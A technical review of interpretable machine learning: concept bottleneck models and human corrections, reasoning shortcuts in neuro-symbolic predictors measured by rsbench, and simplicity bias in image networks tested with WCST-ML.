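ProbCBM gains little from corrections, more because of the knee concepts than the foot concepts. When a user corrects a concept, the model replaces the numbers computed from the picture with one of two fixed sets, one for "present" and one for "absent". During training, ProbCBM adjusts these sets to match its concept detector. If the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two sets end up nearly identical, so the correction discards information from the picture and adds almost nothing. With the discovered concepts, correcting up to three concepts lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%, and correcting all of them only brought it back to 86.1%.

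ECBM computes one representation of the picture and uses it both to detect concepts and to predict the label. The researchers suspected that learning the discovered concepts damaged this representation, so they retrained the model without the concept terms in the training objective. Averaged over four seeds, accuracy before any correction rose from about 75% to 82%. It rose by 11 points on robots with unseen feet and by 6 points on robots with familiar feet.

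Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this damage to learning incomplete concepts. The discovered list also differs from the oracle list by splitting one concept into six narrower ones, some with few examples. The improvement on familiar feet, all of which are on the list, suggests that the splitting may also do harm. A result from the version of the benchmark with rare Drents also suggests this. The four unlisted kinds of feet never appear in that version, yet the corrected CBM reached only 94.1% with the discovered concepts, compared with 97.3% with the oracle ones.

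*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why extra information can fail when inputs change. Correcting concepts in CEM and similar designs leaves this information in place. If the picture is out-of-distribution, the information may be too, and it can mislead the label predictor. The researchers added noise to bird photographs and corrected all the concepts. The plain model became as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but CEM remained clearly worse on noisy ones.

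The proposed model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information for a concept when it is uncertain about that concept. This makes sense for noisy photographs, where the listed concepts still apply and a person can supply them. It would help less with the robots, because if MixCEM discarded all the extra information about an unfamiliar foot, only the listed concepts would remain and the limit of 77% would apply again.

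### Correcting a model with its own answers

To avoid manual annotation, some developers use other models to choose or label concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three automated versions of the concept list. For the first, CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, labelled the twelve discovered concepts. For the second, a language model wrote the concepts. The third used single words that CLIP ranked. With all three lists, true corrections made nearly every model significantly less accurate.

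To find out why, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to "yes" or "no". A score of 0.7 for "pointed feet" became "yes", and a score of 0.3 became "no". These corrections agree with the model's own predictions, so any change in accuracy must come from the rounding.

On robots that received corrections, the CBM trained on CLIP's labels lost 11.3 percentage points with its own answers and 14.7 with the true ones. The loss was 7.8 points with the language model's concepts and 5.2 with the single words, whichever answers were used. The CBM used for these lists passes detailed scores to the label predictor, and Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that its accuracy depends on leakage. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a more extreme form of the problem, in which some recent models bypass the concept bottleneck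 entirely.

With the oracle and discovered concepts, however, using the CBM's own answers did not change its accuracy, because this version passes on only a yes or no. True answers raised its accuracy by about 25 points with the oracle concepts and 28 with the discovered ones. On the discovered concepts, CEM lost 18 points with its own answers but gained 9 with the true ones. It also relied on leakage, but here the benefit of the true answers outweighed the loss of the leaked information.

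Replacing a detailed score with a standard one removes information, but it may also give the label predictor a combination of values that never occurred in training. Either could reduce accuracy, and the test does not separate the two effects. ECBM also predicts the label from the picture until someone intervenes, then switches to the concepts. Its losses of more than 40 points on the automated lists therefore do not measure leakage alone.

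### From robots to real tasks

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains photographs of skin lesions that clinicians annotated for seven concepts. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% in a model trained on the clinicians' annotations. In a model trained on CLIP's labels, accuracy fell from 69.7% to about 60% after up to two corrections and recovered to 68.8% only when every concept was corrected. On 25 species from the CUB bird dataset, full correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human annotations but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with CLIP's labels, in a single run.

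These results support the finding that true corrections can harm models trained on automated concepts. They do not test the missing foot shapes, because neither experiment removes a family of variants from training and then includes it in the test.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. It contains 38,400 generated bird pictures in which one attribute of a species is replaced by another, and concept bottleneck models had trouble identifying the concepts correctly. This shows that unfamiliar combinations can cause errors in more natural-looking pictures. A person could correct these errors because the concepts are on the model's list, whereas the robots' unlisted foot shapes have no entry to correct.

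Skirzyński and colleagues claim that findings carry over to real tasks with the same mechanism, and they give an example from a second benchmark, in which models check Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are, so the rule is fully specified and no deciding concept is missing. The researchers expect the Sudoku results to hold for document checking, where a form is also acceptable only if it meets many conditions.

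The robot benchmark represents a case where an annotator lists the variants in one sample but misses the property they share, and new variants then appear in use. It is believable that an annotator would miss the shared property, since 69 of the 75 participants who described the robots in Williams and Lombrozo's study did not report the pointed-or-flat rule. Whether new variants appear depends on the application. For example, a list of skin patterns compiled at one clinic could leave out a variant that is common at another, but someone would have to show that this happens and that the missing variant affects the diagnosis.

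Assuming that corrections are always right is another simplification. With the oracle concepts, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot. When the expert corrected every concept, accuracy dropped to 86.0%, because the extra corrections included mistakes. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time helped much less. It did no better than guessing on knees, the concept that needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped only the knee answers of the expert and the language model, their results swapped too.

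The main risk, according to Skirzyński and colleagues, is that people will treat a good score on the benchmark as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real data, where accuracy may be lower.

The comparison between the CBM and the ordinary network depends on choices the designers made. The CBM falls behind partly because 40% of the test robots have unfamiliar feet. If the share were 10%, its corrected accuracy with the discovered concepts would be about 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 77% = 90.5%. That is above the network's current 88%, although the network would probably improve too. Whether the incomplete list makes corrections worthless or just less useful therefore depends on how often unlisted variants appear, which for a real task can only be estimated from that task's data.

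## rsbench: tasks whose rules can be satisfied with the wrong concepts

In the robot benchmark, the models had to learn the labelling rule from examples. If the developers supply the rule instead, the model only has to learn to recognise the concepts. It can still take a reasoning shortcut. For example, it might read a 2 and a 3 as a 4 and a 1 and get the right sum.

A neuro-symbolic predictor uses a neural network to extract concepts from the input and a fixed logical rule to compute the label from those concepts. (A concept bottleneck model has the same structure but learns the mapping from concepts to label from data.) Developers usually train these predictors on labels alone, because annotating concepts is expensive. In a driving task, for example, the network has to learn to recognize a red light from labels that only indicate whether the car should stop.

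DeepProbLog, a predictor of this type, treats the network's concept scores as probabilities. Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives a picture 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The car may go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Training raises the probability of the correct label, and when that label is "stop", a high score for either concept is enough to make it probable.

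*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. A network reports a red light whenever the picture shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. Developers then reuse it in a self-driving ambulance, with a new rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency.

| Picture shows | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, confused concepts | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, confused concepts |
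|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | stop | stop | stop | go |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | go |

The confused network makes no errors under the ordinary rule, but in an emergency it makes the ambulance drive at pedestrians. The four rows cover every combination of the two concepts, so a larger training set would not have exposed the confusion.

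Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview they revised in August 2026, that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people only need correct labels under the original rule. The harm comes when people rely on the concepts themselves. An explanation that the car stopped for a red light is false if it stopped for a pedestrian, and a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is worthless if the "pedestrian" concept does not detect them.

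### Counting the readings that fit

Call the network's way of turning true concepts into predicted ones a reading, written α, and call the rule β. A reading fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of true concepts g that occurs there. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if the input always shows the concepts unambiguously and each combination has one label, the number of such readings is the number of different solutions that training cannot tell apart. (This leaves out networks that hedge between several readings.)

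When a network labels pictures of two handwritten bits with the rule XOR, the label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The inputs 00 and 11 share the label 0, so the network can read each of them as either 00 or 11 and still give the correct label, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 ways to read them. The same holds for 01 and 10, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to read all four inputs that fit the rule. Under the rule AND, only 11 has the label 1, so the network must read it correctly. It can read each of the other three inputs as any of those three, which allows 3³ = 27 ways. In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M^M.

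These counts assume that the network processes both bits together, so its reading of one bit can depend on the other. If a single shared reader handles each bit separately, there are only four possible readers: correct, inverted, always 0 and always 1. Two of these, the correct and the inverted, preserve XOR, and only the correct one preserves AND.

Every count here includes the intended reading, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the count. XOR has 15 shortcuts and AND has 26 when the network reads the bits jointly, and they have 1 and 0 when it uses a shared reader. The 2023 theorem also includes the intended reading, but the formula in the 2026 overview subtracts it. The overview still uses the older count's threshold, under which a task has shortcuts when the result is greater than 1. Its own XOR example has one shortcut but a result of exactly 1, so it does not meet that threshold.

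For larger tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program called countrss as part of rsbench, their suite of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. It writes the conditions on a reading as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the formula's solutions, so nobody has to train a model first. They report these counts for three bits:

| Training set | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
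| One example | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if it is 0 | 192 |

The paper calls these the numbers of reasoning shortcuts, but its appendix treats any count above 1 as a sign of shortcuts, which implies that the counts include the intended reading. The arithmetic confirms this, because the numbers match if each predicted bit depends on a different true bit. There are then 6 ways to pair the bits and four possible readers for each pair, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 readings, including the intended one.

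With all eight combinations in the training set, a reading fits AND only if all three readers are correct, which leaves the 6 pairings. For XOR, the network can invert either none or any two of the bits, so 6 × 4 = 24 readings fit. Excluding the intended reading, this leaves 5 shortcuts for AND and 23 for XOR. A single XOR example rules out half of the 384 readings. A single AND example with the label 1 requires every bit to be read as 1, which two of the four readers do for each bit, so 6 × 2³ = 48 readings fit. The other 336 fit an AND example with the label 0.

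Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is the more ambiguous rule in this case. For a network that reads all three bits jointly, AND is more ambiguous, because 7⁷ = 823,543 readings preserve it, compared with 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for XOR. The count therefore depends on the network as well as the rule and the data.

### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. The bit examples show the effects of the rule and the architecture. A small addition task from the 2026 overview shows how much each additional piece of information helps.

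The training set has two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. One shared reader handles every digit. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of these four digits give the correct labels. Each later row of the table keeps the two sums and adds one thing.

| Training information | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
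| Different digits must have different readings | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The product of the digits | 4 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Annotations for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

Developers can encourage the network to read different digits differently by also training it to redraw the picture from the concepts it predicts. If it reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the predicted concept doesn't determine which digit to draw. Developers can instead strengthen the rule by adding comparisons or products. Adding the product leaves four possible readings, although the overview says it leaves only the intended one. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both the sum, 9, and the product, 20, right, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way.

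The extra sums work because 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly. Once it does, 4 + 5 = 9 forces it to read 4 correctly, 5 + 3 = 8 does the same for 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then does the same for 2.

### Ambiguous rules and missing combinations

The eight tasks in rsbench include some whose rule is ambiguous and others that are ambiguous only because training examples are missing.

Ordinary digit addition is unambiguous for a shared reader if the training set contains every pair of digits, because pairs of identical digits determine each reading. Two of the addition tasks leave out pairs to create shortcuts. MNAdd-Half uses only some combinations of the digits 0 to 4, and MNAdd-EvenOdd uses some pairs in which both digits are even or both are odd. A developer could remove these shortcuts by collecting the missing pairs. A third task, MNMath, lets researchers write their own systems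 of equations.

The logic tasks contain ambiguities that more data cannot remove. In MNLogic, each input is a row of handwritten bits, and the label indicates whether they satisfy a logical formula, which can be random or chosen by the researcher. If the formula is XOR, shortcuts remain even when the training set contains every combination of bits.

Kand-Logic shows several images, each containing three coloured shapes, and asks whether the images follow a common pattern, such as all having exactly two shapes of the same colour. The default rule treats colour and shape alike, so the network can read colours as shapes and shapes as colours and still give the right answer.

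In CLE4EVR, the label is positive if a three-dimensional scene contains two objects with the same colour and shape. Bortolotti and colleagues say that, once training covers all colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. But the rule as they state it depends only on whether objects match, so a network that classifies every red object as blue and every blue object as red would also get every label right.

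The two driving tasks, BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, use 21 concepts to decide which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The rule is ambiguous because several concepts each require the car to stop.

### Results in 2024

Bortolotti and colleagues tested two neuro-symbolic predictors, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which replaces true and false with degrees of truth. They also tested a concept bottleneck model (CBM), an ordinary neural network and a classifier built on CLIP's image features. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten random seeds. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

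| Model | MNAdd-EvenOdd, labels | MNAdd-EvenOdd, concepts | SDD-OIA, labels | SDD-OIA, concepts | SDD-OIA, labels under emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

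On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong. It also used only about four of the ten possible digits. Bortolotti and colleagues measure this with "concept collapse", which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible concept values and p is the number the model ever predicts. DeepProbLog averaged 0.61.

The CBM has a higher concept score because the researchers gave it 100 annotated examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. A model that recognised only those four digits would score about 0.4, close to the CBM's 0.44.

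The low label scores of LTN, the ordinary network and CLIP on this task are harder to interpret. A reasoning shortcut gives the right labels, so a model that gets many labels wrong may simply not have learned the task.

Another experiment, with XOR on four bits, avoids this problem. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over five seeds. Each bit had its own reader, so the network could invert none of the bits, any two, or all four and still get every label right. Six of these eight readings invert exactly two bits, which makes half the concepts wrong. The average and the small spread suggest that most runs learned one of these six.

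For the out-of-distribution driving test, the researchers kept the concepts and replaced the rule with the emergency version. DeepProbLog's label score fell by 18 points and LTN's by 10. This is consistent with the networks confusing concepts that the new rule treats differently, but both also made errors under the ordinary rule. The published comparison does not include a model trained with full concept annotations, which would show how much of the fall comes from confused concepts.

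The other models' scores do not support a simple link between good concepts and good performance under a new rule. The CBM had the best concept score but the worst emergency score, and CLIP had the reverse. The ordinary network and CLIP have no separate rule to replace, so their falls of 46 and 9 points need a different explanation. Their concept scores are also less reliable. The researchers estimated them from the models' internal numbers and warn that this method can make the concepts look worse than they are.

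### When the model learns the rule too

Many models that use concepts have no fixed rule and must learn one. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such a model learns its concepts and its rule together from labels alone. If a model calls every 3 a 7 and every 7 a 3, and its rule accounts for the swap, the difference is harmless because people can rename the concepts. A joint reasoning shortcut is a combination of concepts and rule that fits the training data but that renaming cannot turn into the intended one.

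The main example asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. A model could read each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtract the second number from the first. For the training pairs, this gives the correct labels of 0, 0 and 1. For an even–odd pair, it gives −1, which is not a valid label.

If the developers had supplied the correct rule, the same wrong concepts would not have caused an error here, because 0 + 1 is odd. Learning the rule also allows many more shortcuts. For digits up to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned jointly with the concepts. The exact figures depend on which readings and rules the count allows, but the gap widens as the range of digits grows.

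The first test was ordinary addition, which has no joint shortcuts. A bottleneck model with no concept annotations scored 0.98 on labels, 0.99 on concepts and 1.00 on the quality of its rule, so it could recover both the concepts and the rule when the data determined them. When the task was to say whether the sum was odd, with every kind of pair in the training set, the model still scored 0.90 on labels, but its concept score fell to 0.09 and its rule did little better than chance. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 0.99 on labels and 0.43 on concepts.

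The researchers then trained the bottleneck model without even–odd pairs and tested it on them:

| Extra training information | Familiar pairs, labels | Even–odd pairs, labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the correct rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept annotations | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 means the model was wrong almost every time, so it had learned a definite rule rather than guessing. But the labels did not show how to handle an even–odd pair, so there was no evidence against that rule, as with a perfect spurious cue.

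### What the remedies cost

The 2026 overview compares ten ways of preventing reasoning shortcuts when the rule is fixed, and the table covers seven of them. "Worked" means the method prevented every shortcut in the tests the overview cites.

| Remedy | What it requires | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the concepts | People to label them, in the worst case for every combination | Worked on digit and logic tasks, failed on BDD-OIA |
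| Compare inputs with a few labelled examples of each concept | A small number of annotations, and concepts that form separate clusters | Worked on digit and logic tasks, failed on BDD-OIA |
| Add a second task that uses the same concepts | Labels for that task | Worked on digit addition, untested elsewhere |
| Add constraints to the rule | An expert who knows what to change | Untested |
| Make the network redraw the input | A second network and more computing | Worked on digit addition, untested elsewhere |
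| Read each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | Failed on Kand-Logic, otherwise untested |
| Reward varied concept predictions | Very little | Failed on BDD-OIA, otherwise untested |

The effective methods mostly need people to provide more labels, and the methods that need less labelling come with few guarantees. A network that reads the whole picture at once may need many labels, because it might learn the annotated combinations and still misread the others. Reading objects separately reduces this problem, since what the network learns about a digit in one pair then applies to every pair.

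Some remedies do not suit every task. Adding constraints to the rule of addition would change what addition means. Reconstructing the input is practical for digits but very difficult for a street scene, where the network would have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

Joint shortcuts are harder to remove. In the 2025 experiments, concept annotations improved the scores, but three other methods did not improve the concepts or the rule any further, even in combination: reconstructing the input, rewarding varied predictions, and training the network to give altered copies of a picture the same concepts. The last method did stop the models from merging different digits into one concept. Even with full annotations and examples of the correct rule, the bottleneck model's rule scored only 0.69 on even–odd pairs, although its labels scored 0.97.

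If shortcuts remain, a model can still indicate which concepts are doubtful. For an XOR picture showing 1 and 0, the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the correct label, so a suitable model would give each a probability of one half. Many predictors cannot do this because they score each concept independently. If they give each bit an even chance of being 1, they also give (1, 1) and (0, 0) a probability of one quarter each, and both produce the wrong label.

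A method called bears instead trains several networks to learn different shortcuts and averages their predictions. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights and another may classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them classify green lights the same way. People should first annotate the concepts on which the networks differ. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough, but training them all takes more computation than training one.

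### Real and generated driving scenes

BDD-OIA, the most realistic task in rsbench, has 16,082 training pictures from real dashcams. Its ambiguity comes from actual traffic law, which requires drivers to stop for both pedestrians and red lights. Bortolotti and colleagues describe confusing the two as a common shortcut on this dataset. None of the four remedies that researchers have tried on it prevented every shortcut, although two of them worked on both the digit and the logic tasks. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless say it is difficult to estimate how often reasoning shortcuts occur in real applications, because the known cases come mainly from benchmarks.

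Researchers create part of the difficulty of BDD-OIA themselves, because they usually withhold the dataset's concept annotations and train on the actions alone. This is a reasonable way to study tasks for which annotations are too expensive, but a company building a self-driving car would have good reason to pay for labels on pedestrians.

SDD-OIA is a synthetic replacement for BDD-OIA with the same actions, concepts and default rule. Its generator first picks the actions, then picks a set of concepts that produces them, and then renders a 3D traffic scene with those concepts. The dataset has 6,820 training images and 1,000 out-of-distribution ones. Researchers can choose which combinations of concepts appear in training and which appear only in the test, whereas BDD-OIA is limited to the combinations that dashcams recorded.

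This control makes the results less informative about real roads. The combinations in the training set determine which shortcuts fit, and in SDD-OIA the generator's settings, not traffic, determine those combinations. If pedestrians and red lights appear together more or less often than they do in a city, the network may learn a different confusion than it would from real scenes. The fall in DeepProbLog's score from 0.80 to 0.62 therefore shows that changing the rule can harm a predictor trained on these scenes, but it does not estimate the harm on real ones.

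It is also unclear whether the theory behind the counts applies to real pictures, because it assumes that the input always shows the true concepts unambiguously. Bortolotti and colleagues exclude BDD-OIA from the tasks that countrss can handle because it does not satisfy the program's assumptions, whereas the 2026 overview says that BDD-OIA's concepts can be determined unambiguously. The generator records what a rendered scene contains, but in a dashcam picture a parked van may hide most of a pedestrian.

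The concept annotations in BDD-OIA allow a more direct check. Researchers can apply the emergency rule to the annotated concepts to find the correct action for each real picture, then compare it with the action of a predictor trained only on the ordinary rule. Pictures with a pedestrian but no red light would be the disambiguating examples.

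## The card-sorting test for neural networks, where colour, shape and size agree

Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which several cues predict the label equally well, then checked which cue each network followed. They call the test WCST-ML, short for Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners. Such a test is needed because counting the rules that fit a training set does not show which one a network will learn.

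In the original Wisconsin test, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes it, a person matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without knowing which of these counts. Feedback after each match lets the person work out the rule. After several correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, so the test measures how readily people give up a rule that has stopped working. WCST-ML does not measure this ability, because its rule never changes and the network gets no feedback during the test.

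### The diagonal and the other cells

Suppose each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, with the shapes and colours each numbered 1 to 3. The combinations form a grid of nine cells, with colours as rows and shapes as columns. The training set contains only the three cells on the diagonal, where colour and shape have the same number, and that number is the label. With K cues that each take L values, the grid has Lᴷ cells, and L of them are on the diagonal. A version with four cues that each take three values trains networks on 3 of 81 combinations.

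The test uses pictures from every cell. The researchers label these pictures by one cue at a time and compute an "unbiased accuracy" for each cue k:

accₖ(f) = (1 / Lᴷ) × Σ Pr[f(X) = iₖ]

The sum runs over all cells. X is a picture from the cell, f(X) is the network's answer, and iₖ is the index of the cell's value for cue k.

A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% by the colour labels. By the shape labels, it is right only when the colour and the shape have the same number, which happens in the diagonal cells. Each colour appears equally often with all L shapes, and only one of these matches, so the average score is 1/L, or 33.3% with three values. A network that guesses also scores 1/L, but on every cue.

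Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a network can get them while following a definite rule. For example, if there are three cues with two values each, a network that gives the answer most of the cues support is right on every diagonal picture and scores 75% on each cue.

### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind. It used small black-and-white pictures from three classes, each containing two cues. One was a scatter of pixels, either spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corners. The other was a set of three symbols, each a plus sign or a cross, whose combination identified the class.

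A network trained on both cues was right 96% of the time when a test picture contained only the scatter, but only 33% of the time, no better than guessing, when it contained only the symbols. It could have learned the symbols, because the same kind of network reached 100% when trained on them alone, but that took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter. When the researchers gave 23% of the training pictures the wrong scatter for their class, accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85%, so the network used the harder cue once the easier one became less reliable.

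*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an equally extreme result for several kinds of network. When every feature predicted the label perfectly, scrambling the simplest one reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. In one of the tasks, MNIST-CIFAR, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. Either one is enough to determine the class, but the networks used only the digit.

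For WCST-ML, Scimeca and colleagues used two existing image datasets, DSprites and UTKFace. DSprites contains simple shapes on a black background in every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. The researchers added four colours, bringing the total to 2,949,120 images. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces annotated for age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had three values in the DSprites experiments and two in the UTKFace experiments, so the UTKFace experiments used two age ranges and two of the five ethnicity categories.

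The researchers trained three quite different designs: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them. They trained each ten times from different random starting points.

On DSprites, all three designs scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the Vision Transformer scored about 33.3% on everything else, as the formula predicts for a model that follows colour alone. ResNet20 relied less exclusively on colour and also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the models used size instead.

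On the faces, ethnicity had the highest score in all three designs, followed by gender and then age. When ethnicity was left out, gender scored highest. Scimeca and colleagues warn that networks may rely on skin colour when it predicts the label as well as a more acceptable cue does. This is a concern even if the exact scores would change with other ethnic groups or age ranges.

No face cue dominated as colour had on DSprites. The networks classified diagonal faces perfectly, but none of the three annotated cues accounted for this, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. This is plausible, since the annotations leave out many differences between the photographs, such as hairstyle. But a network that combined the three annotated cues, like the majority rule above, would also be perfect on the diagonal without following any single cue. Looking at the answers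 cell by cell would help to separate these explanations. If faces with the same age range, gender and ethnicity got different answers, something else about the pictures must have affected the answers.

### Are colour rules more common?

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly a setting of these parameters fits the training data. On a diagonal dataset, the loss can be zero whether the network classifies by colour or by shape, so the loss cannot explain why training nearly always produces a network that classifies by colour. Scimeca and colleagues propose that far more parameter settings make the network classify by colour than by the other cues.

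To study settings that ordinary training rarely reaches, they first trained ResNet20 on pictures from every cell, labelled by a single cue. This gave them networks that definitely followed shape, for example. They then compared the surroundings of these solutions in three ways:

- They changed the parameters in random directions and measured the loss on the diagonal data. It rose slowly around the colour solutions and steeply around the orientation solutions. In the usual picture of the loss as a landscape, colour solutions lie in wide, flat valleys.
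- They moved each solution a random distance away and trained it again on diagonal data. A network that started near a colour solution returned to colour even from far away. Networks that started near the other solutions increasingly switched to colour as the distance grew.
- They looked for a path of settings from a colour solution to an orientation solution along which the diagonal loss stayed close to zero. Such a path exists, and the networks on it followed colour until close to the orientation end.

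The path also illustrates the ambiguity directly, since a network can change from one rule to another without any sign of it in the training loss.

The researchers attribute the abundance of colour rules to their simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. According to earlier theory, the probability p(f) that randomly chosen parameters produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is an approximation to the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Each additional unit of complexity lowers this upper limit by the same factor. Complex functions must therefore be rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too.

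Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so as a substitute the researchers trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of parameters and recorded the smallest that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank by ResNet20's preference | Rank by distance at which the cue survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
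| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity ranking matches the order of preference exactly. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison covers only four cues. Ranking the cues by distance swaps size and shape, which weakens the claim that a larger region of parameter space explains every preference.

Simplicity also depends on the network. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) shows that random networks' tendency to compute simple functions depends on their depth, the spread of their random parameters and their activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. The tendency is strong with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), it begins to disappear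 with some other activation functions when the random parameters vary widely, although such settings are unusual in practice. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds a form of this tendency in common network designs before any training, so the training procedure cannot be the only cause.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used this dependence to change what networks learn. They optimised an activation function for each task instead of choosing one in advance. On shortcut-learning tasks, different activation functions led networks to use different image features. For ordinary image classification, the optimised functions were hardly better than ReLU. The preference for simple cues is therefore partly a design choice, and it usually works well for images.

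### A complex rule where a simple one would do

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) found in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning* that some networks learn a complicated rule even when a straight line separates the classes, so networks don't always learn the simplest rule.

They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five. To the three colour channels of each photograph they added a fourth channel containing artificial noise and a faint pattern v. The pattern was added with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other:

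x = εyv + w

Here y is +1 or −1, ε is the strength of the pattern, and w is noise that does not overlap with it. A weighted sum of the pixels in this channel is enough to recover y perfectly. Recognising the group from the photograph is much harder, because each group contains five kinds of object.

A fully connected network always used the artificial channel. Two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it for some choices of v, but for others they ignored it and used only the photographs, even though this gave them lower test accuracy. Whether they used it depended on how sensitive the untrained network was to changes in the direction of v. If the network barely responded to the pattern before training, it learned from the photographs instead.

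This disproves the idea that networks always prefer the rule with the simplest geometry. It is weaker evidence against the explanation from Scimeca and colleagues, who measure complexity by what a ResNet can learn easily. A pattern that takes one line to write down may be very hard for a particular network to learn. In a test by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, ResNet-18 performed poorly when both patterns lay in directions to which it was insensitive. But if "simple" means "easy for this network", researchers must measure how easily that network learns each cue before they can use the explanation to make predictions.

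The experiment also shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does. The researchers chose the amount of noise to produce a clear change from one behaviour to the other.

### How much evidence a better cue needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea of simplicity into a prediction about the size of the training set. They compare rules by the number of bits needed to describe the rule and then the training labels:

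total cost = L + N × D

L is the cost of describing the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes because its predictions are imperfect. A simple rule has a low L. A more accurate one has a low D, which matters more as N grows. The better rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds

(L_better − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_better)

For example, suppose a colour rule takes 1,000 bits to encode and wastes 0.2 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits to encode and wastes none. The shape rule uses fewer bits in total after 4,000 / 0.2 = 20,000 examples.

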